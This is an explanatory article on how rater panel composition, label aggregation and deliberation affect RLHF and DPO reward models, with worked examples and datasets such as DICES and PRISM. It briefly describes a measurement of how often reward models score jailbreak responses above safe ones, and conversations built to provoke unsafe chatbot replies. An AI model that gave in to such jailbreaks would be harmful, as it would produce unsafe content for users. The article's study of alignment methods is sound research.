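# How rater panel composition and deliberation format change learned reward models

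## How raters' judgments become a reward model, and what "better aligned" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments about which answers are better. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it still tends to continue a question with more web text instead of answering it. Developers therefore show two or more of its answers to raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), record which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Usually the developer also trains a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' choices and can then score answers that no person has seen.

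The scores come from the raters, so they reflect the raters' views. Most developers have hired contract workers who judge alone. A developer could instead change the panel's composition (who the raters are, and in what proportions) or its deliberation format (whether and how raters exchange reasons before giving a final label). Whether either change improves the feedback depends on what "better" means. Better feedback could match the developer's policy more closely, be correct more often, or more accurately reflect what the public thinks or what it would think after some study. Improving feedback in one of these ways can make it worse in another.

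### From a preference pair to a score

The standard method dates from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking splits into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label showing which ranked higher. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

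Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that a preference label identifies the chosen response only as better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Some teams let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but the team reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

To turn wins into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B:

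P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if three in four raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

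The reward model is itself usually a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is much larger. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

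The formula gives each response one underlying strength and treats the raters' choices as noisy measurements of it. It has no term for the rater, so it treats disagreement between two people who want different things the same way as one person's inconsistency. The scores learned from a divided panel are therefore some blend of its members' preferences.

In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is:

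average reward − β × (KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Without the penalty, training can push the language model toward odd text that scores well only because no rater judged anything like it.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, developers can run reinforcement learning without raters. Lambert also reports that in most popular datasets for training directly on preference pairs, a strong AI model chooses the preferred response. Human panels therefore probably matter most where no automatic check exists, which is the case for many questions on which people disagree.

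### Training without a separate reward model

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips both steps by training the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The main experiments on rater panels use DPO, so researchers compute "the reward model" in those experiments from the language model's probabilities.

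The derivation starts from the objective above. For any reward r, mathematicians already knew the form of the language model that maximizes it. Let p(y) be the probability that this best model gives to response y on some prompt, and q(y) the probability under the starting model, which DPO calls the reference model. Then:

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

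r(y) = β log [p(y)/q(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z, so it cancels, and the loss needs nothing but probabilities that a computer can read off the two models:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(chosen)/q(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected)/q(rejected)])

The term β log [p(y)/q(y)] is the implicit reward, which is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. With β at 0.1, a response that has become twice as likely has an implicit reward of 0.07. For the model to predict a 73 percent preference for the chosen response, training must raise its odds against the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes at each word can produce a shift this large, because the probability of a whole response is a product over perhaps hundreds of words.

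Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit form can represent every set of rewards that Bradley–Terry preferences can distinguish. In principle, a panel's views therefore affect a DPO-trained model just as they affect an explicit reward model.

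Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, the rejected one by more, and nobody is quite sure which unseen responses become more likely as a result. DPO also performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. For research on panels, it probably matters more that the basic loss ignores how strong or how widely shared a preference was. If a team takes a majority vote before training, a 51-to-49 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same training example.

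### Three decisions about the panel

A designer shapes raters' influence on the reward model by choosing who rates, whether they talk first, and how to combine their labels. InstructGPT shows how easily a team can make all three choices based on cost and convenience.

OpenAI screened applicants for rating work with a test and hired mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. This was ordinary practice. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that almost all the recent ones on training language models relied on crowdworkers, while at least 13 used their own authors for part of the work. In Kirk and colleagues' reading, many of the papers assumed that people share one stable set of preferences.

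Ouyang and colleagues describe no step in which raters discussed a case before labeling it. But the team answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, so the researchers' view of a hard case could spread to every rater. A shared channel like this makes it harder to guarantee independent labels, meaning labels that raters give without seeing other raters' answers or reasons.

The third decision is how to aggregate labels. A team that collects several labels per pair can take a majority vote, average them, keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees, or train on every label separately. OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, so there was no vote, and fitting the reward model blended 40 people's preferences across thousands of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the average rater may be the wrong target. They suggest that when a text affects a minority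 group, the labels of its members might deserve more weight.

To test whether the choice of raters mattered within their team, they split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the left-out group, against 72.4 percent on raters whose labels were used in training. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening, so the result is weak evidence about how a reward model would perform on a panel recruited another way.

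### What a rater's judgment is for

Sensible answers to those three questions depend on why the designer consults raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds three reasons in the technical literature. Researchers seldom state these reasons and often mix them.

In the extension model, raters stand in for the designer, who has no time to judge every case. A good rater guesses what the designer would have said, and the designer is free to overrule any label. In the evidence model, raters know or notice things the designer does not, so it would be irrational for the designer to ignore their labels. In the authority model, a label counts because of who gives it. The raters represent the people the system affects, and the designer has handed them the decision. In Coyne's terms, evidence gives the designer a reason to believe something, while authority gives a reason to act.

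A lone crowdworker has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to follow them. Coyne thinks this is possible even though the developer hires the raters, writes the questions and picks the voting rule, because governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison holds only for developers who do keep their distance. Coyne warns that companies could advertise public input while retaining control, and so appear to shed responsibility for harm.

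The evidence model covers two cases that call for different panels, since raters can supply evidence about a fact (is this dosage right?) or about a community's opinion (do people here find this word offensive?). For facts, and especially for harms that outsiders tend to overlook, Coyne argues for diversity, meaning a wide range of experience in whatever proportions. For opinion, the panel must be representative, with each group present roughly in its share of the population. A panel of one person from each of twenty backgrounds is very diverse, but it would measure opinion poorly because it gives small and large groups equal weight.

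Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension. The InstructGPT team scored applicants partly on their agreement with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. But its instructions asked raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without telling them whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suspects that such vagueness accounts for some of the low agreement in the field, but offers no experiment to test this.

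### Four yardsticks

Each role implies a standard for judging the labels. If raters act on the designer's behalf, the standard is the designer's rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a written rule of this kind, a public document on intended behavior that the company uses in training and evaluation. If raters give evidence about a fact, the standard is the correct answer, and if they give evidence about opinion, it is the population's current views.

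Authority is harder to turn into a yardstick, because a body with authority settles the matter itself and there is no separate correct answer to check its decision against. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". Coyne's conditions don't include discussion, but legislatures hear evidence and argue before they vote, and a decision that binds everyone has a stronger claim to authority if those who made it understood the issue. This suggests a fourth yardstick, the population's considered views, meaning what a representative group would conclude after good information and a fair exchange of reasons. A researcher could check a panel against it by convening a second panel under the same conditions and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusions.

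The table sets out what follows for the design of a panel. The entries on raters, checks and combination follow Coyne's recommendations.

| Yardstick | Role of the raters | Who should rate | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's rule | Extend the designer's judgment | People who judge as the designer would | The designer's own labels; agreement among raters | A majority vote is usually enough |
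| Correct answer | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Agreement among raters | A majority vote is usually enough |
| Present views | Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Neither designer labels nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Considered views | Authority | A random, representative panel | Neither designer labels nor agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is the common default |

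Coyne would choose different rows for different parts of a model's behavior. Raters can judge tone of voice by the designer's rule and medical dosage by the correct answer, with a separate panel and separate instructions for each. Sometimes a developer can also compare one standard with another. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their current views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and the company changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

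### One contested prompt

One of Coyne's examples is whether a language model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Suppose response A states that Joe Biden won, and response B politely declines to answer. A developer whose rule is to stay out of disputed elections draws 100 raters by lottery so that they resemble the public. When the raters label alone, 45 choose A and 55 choose B. After a weekend of reading court rulings and talking in small groups, the same 100 people would choose A by 70 to 30. These numbers are invented.

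The verdict on the panel depends on the standard, even though the raters and their labels stay the same. The panel did well judged by the designer's rule, since most raters chose to decline. It did badly judged by the correct answer, because that majority rejected a true statement in favor of a response that gives no answer. It is an excellent measure of the public's present views if the developer keeps the 45-to-55 split, but a majority vote would record the public as unanimous. It fails as a measure of considered views, because it gets both the majority position and the proportions wrong.

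People may also disagree about which standard applies. Coyne assigns this prompt to the authority model, arguing that refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy even though the fact is settled. A developer who reads it as a plain factual question would want the correct answer and care little how the public splits. Rafailov and colleagues lean that way in a similar case, where they say a model should learn about a misconception that half the population believes but not assert it in half of its answers.

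### When agreement is a merit

Developers often judge the quality of labels by how far raters agree. The raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. But two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices, so researchers usually correct for chance. The best-known correction is Cohen's κ, for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

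A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50 percent, 73 percent observed agreement gives a κ of 0.46. Fleiss' κ extends κ to more than two raters. Krippendorff's α compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and handles missing labels and graded scales.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in this line of work, the researchers made the same choice as their hired raters only 38 percent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 percent on summaries. Random guessing would have matched 25 percent of the time, so the corrected agreement (κ) is about 0.17 and 0.28, low but above chance. The same paper warns against letting the raters who trained a model also evaluate it. A good result would show that the model had fitted those raters, but not whether they were judging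 the right thing.

When a standard exists outside the panel, such as the designer's rule or the correct answer, agreement is a good sign because raters aiming at the same target should reach similar judgments. But agreement does not guarantee that the raters are right, since raters who all share a misconception will agree perfectly on the wrong judgment.

When a panel is meant to measure a public's present views, high agreement can be a sign of a bad sample. In the election example, two people drawn at random from a public split 55 to 45 would agree about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505), so a panel with 90 percent agreement on that prompt would represent that public badly. A developer who removed the raters with the most unusual answers to reduce noise would also remove some of the views the panel was meant to measure.

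When the aim is to capture raters' considered views, a rise in agreement after discussion is weak evidence that the labels improved. Raters who have read the same briefing and heard one another's reasons may well agree more, but this may be because they learned something, gave way to a confident speaker, or simply wanted to finish. κ would be the same in each case.

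## What theory predicts when raters differ or influence one another

Suppose a developer recruits raters from two groups and asks them to compare responses A and B to one prompt. Members of group 1 prefer A with probability 0.6, and members of group 2 with probability 0.05. These made-up numbers are enough to calculate the reward difference between A and B that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for different panels, and how it changes when the raters vote or talk to each other.

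### Two groups and one score gap

If all the raters come from group 1, 60 percent of the labels favor A, and the score gap (A minus B) is the log odds, log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. If they all come from group 2, 5 percent of the labels favor A, and the gap is log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94.

On a 70/30 panel, the share of labels favoring A is the weighted average 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.435, and the gap is log(0.435/0.565) = −0.26. B now scores higher, although most panelists belong to the group that leans towards A. With equal numbers from each group, the share falls to 0.325 and the gap to −0.73. Group 1 would need about 82 percent of the seats for A to score higher.

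Averaging the two groups' gaps would instead give 0.7 × 0.41 + 0.3 × (−2.94) = −0.60 for the 70/30 panel. The pooled fit is much closer to zero because the logistic function flattens at its ends, so the fit depends far more on how many raters are on each side than on how strongly they feel. For example, if group 2 came to dislike A even more, so that only 1 percent of its labels favored A, its gap would widen from −2.94 to −4.60, but the pooled share favoring A would drop by only 1.2 points.

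*Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes training on the majority's choice as standard practice for teams that collect several labels per pair. Suppose three raters from the 70/30 pool label each pair of this kind. A wins if all three choose it (0.435³ = 0.082) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.435² × 0.565 = 0.321). A's total chance of winning is therefore 0.403, which moves the gap from −0.26 to −0.39. Majority voting exaggerates B's lead, and using more raters per pair exaggerates it further. Dropping every pair on which the three raters disagree triples the original gap and discards 74 percent of the pairs.

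| Panel | Labels used for training | Labels favoring A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | Every label | 60% | +0.41 |
| 70/30 | Every label | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| 50/50 | Every label | 32.5% | −0.73 |
| 70/30 | Majority of three | 40.3% | −0.39 |
| 70/30 | Majority of nine | 34.4% | −0.65 |
| 70/30 | Unanimous threes only | 31.3% | −0.78 |

If the public is split 70/30 and the standard is its present views, training on every label from a 70/30 panel is the only one of these options that reproduces the split. Even then, the figures assume that the reward model fits the label shares exactly, which real models may not do. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward gaps were about as wide on pairs that divided raters as on pairs they agreed on, even after training on all the labels.

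### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. With more than two responses, a response's score therefore depends on the other responses as well as on the raters. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

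Suppose the 70/30 panel also compares A and B with a third response, C, which is a slightly worse version of A. If 90 percent of labels favor A over C and 60 percent favor B over C, A wins 43.5 percent of the time against B and 90 percent against C, an average of 67 percent. B wins 56.5 percent against A and 60 percent against C, an average of 58 percent. A's best-fitting score is now about 0.25 above B's, whereas without C it was 0.26 below, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The choice of responses shown to raters can therefore reverse a result that the developer might attribute to the panel.

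B is also a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head, but the Borda count passes it over. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that favoring broadly acceptable options in this way could explain why some models seem like a "safe average". According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), however, Xiao and colleagues showed that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities when a single rater labels each comparison. The "majority" on a pair with one label is just that rater's choice, so this result doesn't show that RLHF follows the majority of the population.

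Borda count also differs from average utility, the average benefit people get from a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This change helps the majority slightly but hurts the poorer students a great deal.

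The same thing can happen with groups 1 and 2. Suppose each rater chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, so that +0.41 and −2.94 measure how much a member of each group gains from A over B. On an 85/15 panel, A gets 51.75 percent of the labels, and the fitted gap is +0.07. But the average gain is 0.85 × 0.41 − 0.15 × 2.94 = −0.10, so people would be better off on average with B. On the 70/30 panel, B is ahead on both measures.

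Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if raters' departures from the average behave like the same well-behaved random noise for every response. Outside such cases, no algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, because different groups can produce the same labels. In the example, a 60 percent share for A could come from a group in which everyone wavers, or from one in which 60 percent always choose A and 40 percent always choose B. The second group's labels would also look the same whether its members cared intensely or hardly at all.

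An experiment in the same paper demonstrates this blending, using two sets of instructions instead of two groups of people. Some Anthropic raters judged which response was more helpful, and others judged which was less harmful. The team then measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response to a "jailbreak" (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) above a safe one. The rate was 52 percent after training on the helpfulness labels, 4 percent on the harmlessness labels and 25 percent on both together. When the model trained on both sets predicted a range of scores for each response, and the team judged the response by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13 percent. But this method can work against a developer who wants to serve a small group's strong preference, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences can be dangerous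 too.

### How much the average user can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion, which is the average utility of the best possible model divided by that of the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that users could get as little as half the average utility of the best possible model.

Gölz and colleagues assume that every rater assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(s × (u(A) − u(B))). The number s, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) At s = 5, a rater picks the response with the higher utility 99 percent of the time when the utilities are 1 and 0, and 62 percent of the time when they differ by 0.1.

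If each user supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)),

which is about 2.5 at s = 5 and close to s/2 for larger values. The proof builds a population that no method can read. Take s = 5 and let about 20 percent of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. These proportions make every comparison come out 50–50, so the labels look like coin tosses and the developer can only guess which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others.

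| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, at most of order s² | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee without using scores. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. On the 70/30 panel with A, B and C, it would choose B every time if the KL limit allowed it.

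The exponential entry arises when the compared responses differ from those the starting model tends to write. The learned reward is then most accurate for responses that raters saw often, but the KL limit forces the trained model to choose among others whose scores are inaccurate. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the exponential loss comes entirely from this mismatch. Without it, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This result is more reassuring for teams that collect comparisons on their own model's fresh output than for teams that reuse an old dataset.

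All of these bounds are worst cases that hold even with unlimited raters, so a larger panel of the same kind would not lower them, but more information about each rater might. Gölz and colleagues point out that if each user gives two or more comparisons, an elaborate method could in principle use the patterns within that user's answers.

A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can also serve different responses to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best guarantee to every named group at once, including overlapping ones, provided that membership is known during both training and use. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person,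 distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are far below the theory's worst cases. The approach suits matters of taste, but it can't determine what a model should say when everyone must get the same answer.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take on the harder case of one model for everybody. They start from the same weighted average of group preferences that produced 0.435 above. They then prove that a single reward model must fall short for a group by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the panel shrinks. Their alternative is to train for whichever group is currently worst off:

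maximize over models: (lowest average reward in any group) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The method requires fixing the number of groups in advance and fitting a separate reward model for each. Raters' group membership can be unknown. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

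Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with opposed tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing. A language model trained on the lopsided data beat the untrained one in 55 percent of comparisons judged by the majority's taste and 45 percent judged by the minority's. A model given max-min training on data with equal numbers from each group won 57.5 and 60 percent, respectively. This is a favorable test, since real people seldom fall into two clean clusters.

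Whether the panel is split 70/30 or 50/50 between Groups 1 and 2 does not change how this objective treats them, provided that each group supplies enough labels to train its own reward model.

The result does depend on how the developer compares one group's reward with another's. Only score differences matter, so each group's zero point is arbitrary. Without the KL penalty, if the developer sets each group's less-preferred response at 0, group 1 gets 0.41 from A and group 2 gets 2.94 from B. The max-min solution is then to give A 88 percent of the time, because group 1 has so little to gain. If the developer instead sets each group's favorite at 0, so that rewards measure losses, the solution is to give A only 12 percent of the time, because group 2 has so much to lose. The labels are identical in both cases, so a developer who adopts max-min training has to make a judgment about fairness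 that the raters' comparisons can't supply.

### When one answer is correct

The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent, then larger odd-numbered groups are right more often than smaller ones, and their accuracy approaches 100% as they grow.

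If three raters are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time, and with nine raters this rises to 90.1 percent. When each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40 percent of the time, as may happen with a popular misconception, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time with three raters and 26.7 percent with nine.

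This is the same calculation that turned 43.5 percent into 40.3 for the 70/30 panel. A vote removes errors when B is correct, but if the choice between A and B is a matter of taste, it removes part of a minority's preferences.

How to read a split vote also depends on whether the goal is to estimate opinion or to identify the correct answer. Suppose six of nine raters choose A. The estimate of opinion is 67 percent for A, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. But if one of the two answers is correct, both are equally likely beforehand, and each rater is independently right 70 percent of the time, the odds that A is correct are (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1. That is a probability of 93 percent and a score gap of 2.5. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), a study of 39 sets of human labels, found this kind of underconfidence when vote shares were used as probabilities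 of the correct label.

Panels with the same average accuracy can differ in how often their majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a theorem by Hoeffding on the best way to distribute a given average accuracy. For three voters averaging 70 percent, the best jury has two members who are always right and one who is right 10 percent of the time, since the first two always form a correct majority. A lone expert, however, can be outvoted. If an expert who is right 90 percent of the time joins two raters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the panel also averages 70 percent, but its majority is right 79.2 percent of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the expert alone.

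### Correlated errors

Independence is the premise most likely to fail, because raters read the same websites, follow the same guidelines and fall for the same fluent but wrong answers. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence and competence are in basic tension. For example, a shared briefing may make every rater more accurate but also lead them all to miss the same errors.

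Survey statisticians have a simple correction. If any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, then n raters carry roughly as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.3, ten raters provide as much information as 2.7 independent raters, and a hundred provide as much as 3.3. This effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many people the developer hires. Reducing ρ to 0.1 raises it to 5.3 for the original ten, a larger gain than adding ninety raters at ρ = 0.3. This is the best theoretical argument for a diverse panel when the goal is to find the correct answer, because people with different experience may make different mistakes. The argument fails if the groups differ in background but rely on the same sources.

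The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it can overstate the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose each rater is right 70 percent of the time but, with probability one half, copies a shared opinion leader who is equally accurate. Two raters' errors are correlated only when both copy, so ρ = 0.5² = 0.25 and the ceiling is four independent votes. But when the leader is wrong, each rater is right only 35 percent of the time, and the majority of a large panel is almost sure to be wrong too. The majority is therefore right 70 percent of the time, no better than a single rater. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) works out general translations between copying and correlation.

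Other kinds of dependence do less damage. If all raters share one opinion on 30 percent of items and judge independently on the rest, a majority of three is right 75.9 percent of the time, and a majority of a very large panel is right 91 percent of the time. This fits a theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who replaced the independence premise with a more defensible one and found that large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

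Discussion can raise ρ quickly. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model groups of language models in which each round of talk removes a fixed share α of the remaining disagreement:

ρ after t rounds = 1 − (1 − starting ρ) × (1 − α)^t

If ten raters behaved this way, with ρ starting at 0.2 and α at 0.3, two rounds would raise ρ to 0.61 and cut the effective number of votes from 3.6 to 1.5. But α doesn't distinguish raters who drop a wrong answer from raters who drop a right one, and the panel's accuracy also depends on which of these is more common.

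### What raters can gain by talking

Raters can also differ in what they know. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three failures of voting that discussion can repair. A vote without discussion overcounts widely known evidence, so a news story that five raters rely on counts five times. It gives a rater who checked a drug dosage no more weight than one who guessed. It also misses conclusions that follow only from combining what different raters know. Their theorems generally favor deliberation, but they also find four kinds of exception in which discussion makes the majority less accurate, in each case by worsening the overcounting.

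Bauer and Haret (2026, *You All Need to Hear This*) show how an honest exchange of evidence can turn a correct majority into a unanimous error. In their model, each person finds a few items of evidence and backs the option with more items. Those who disagree with the majority then disclose the evidence for their own side, and everyone updates. In one example, five items favor A and four favor B, so A is correct. Two of three people hold two items for A and one for B, and the third holds one for A and two for B, so the vote is 2 to 1 for A. The dissenter then reveals two items for B that the others lacked, and both switch to B. The discussion ends there, with everyone wrong, because nobody is left to argue for A.

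The outcome in a large group depends on how much each person knew at the start. If 60 of 100 items of evidence favor A, the first vote is almost certainly right. If everyone began with 40 items or fewer, disclosing all the evidence for B leaves no one supporting A, and the group reaches the wrong answer. If they began with between 41 and 63, the majority switches to B after one round, but some people still support A, and the evidence they disclose in the second round brings everyone back to A. With 69 or more, the majority supports A throughout. The theorem covers odd numbers of items. Bauer and Haret think the low range is the realistic one. Stopping after one round is therefore risky, but further rounds help only if somebody still disagrees. A moderator could avoid this error by asking both sides for their evidence before anyone revises their vote.

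The model leaves out strategic behavior and people's ability to reject weak evidence. It also treats the initial search for information as given, but *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies* (2024) finds that the prospect of discussion can lead people to gather less information and rely on others to do it.

These models roughly predict when discussion is worthwhile. If a panel talks until it agrees, its single answer has to be right more often than a majority vote among the same people without discussion. When independent raters are each right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time with three raters and 90.1 percent with nine. Independent voting should therefore do better when each rater is fairly reliable, they know much the same things, and the developer can pay for many labels per item. Discussion should do better when one or two raters hold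 a decisive fact, when the panel is small, or when most people start out wrong, since adding voters then makes a wrong majority more likely. If raters' errors are already strongly correlated, discussion sacrifices less independence and doesn't need to be as accurate to beat the vote.

None of this applies when the developer wants to measure the public's current views. Discussion then has no error to correct, and any change it makes to raters' judgments moves the labels away from those views.

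### Discussion that only copies the majority

Suppose three raters from the 70/30 pool label a pair independently and then discuss it. No one offers a new reason, and any lone dissenter gives in. The final label is A exactly when at least two of the three first chose A, which has probability 0.403. The fitted gap is −0.39, the same as for a majority vote without discussion. If the developer trains on all three final labels, the gap is still −0.39, because each pair now contributes three copies of one verdict. The dataset looks three times as large and perfectly consistent, but the discussion has added no information to the original labels.

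Suppose instead that the speaking order is random and everyone defers to whoever speaks first. The final label then favors A with probability 0.435, the same as if the developer had paid one rater instead of three, and the gap returns to −0.26.

Researchers who compare a discussing panel with single raters can therefore mistake the effect of voting for the effect of discussion. The fair comparison is between the panel's decision and a majority vote over the labels its members gave before they talked.

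## How much raters disagree, and how far it follows group lines

The calculations above assumed two groups with very different preferences, and every member of a group had the same probability of preferring A. If real opinion follows age, race or nationality that closely, a developer can bring in missing views by setting quotas. Quotas will help much less if people of the same background disagree with one another, or if the same person gives different answers on different days.

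### Three datasets that keep the disagreement

Most teams collect three to five labels per item, which is too few to show who disagrees with whom. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected over a hundred per item for *DICES Dataset*. For the more balanced of their two samples, they hired 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups (three age bands crossed with four racial or ethnic groups). Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe. The team then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

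The remaining 104 raters called conversations safe just over 60 percent of the time, unsafe 33 percent and unsure 6 percent. In-house safety experts, who also write guidelines for raters, labeled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. In 30 percent of conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4 percent the reverse. The crowd missed many violations if the designer's rule is the standard, but if the labels are treated as opinions, the experts are stricter than the raters.

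For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples of the UK and US matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose themselves. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two of them seldom judged the same text, so PRISM is poorly suited to measuring how often raters disagree about the same item.

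Participants largely agreed that a language model should be accurate, but differed widely on whether it should reflect their own values. Before the conversations, they rated how important various qualities are in a model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 15. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

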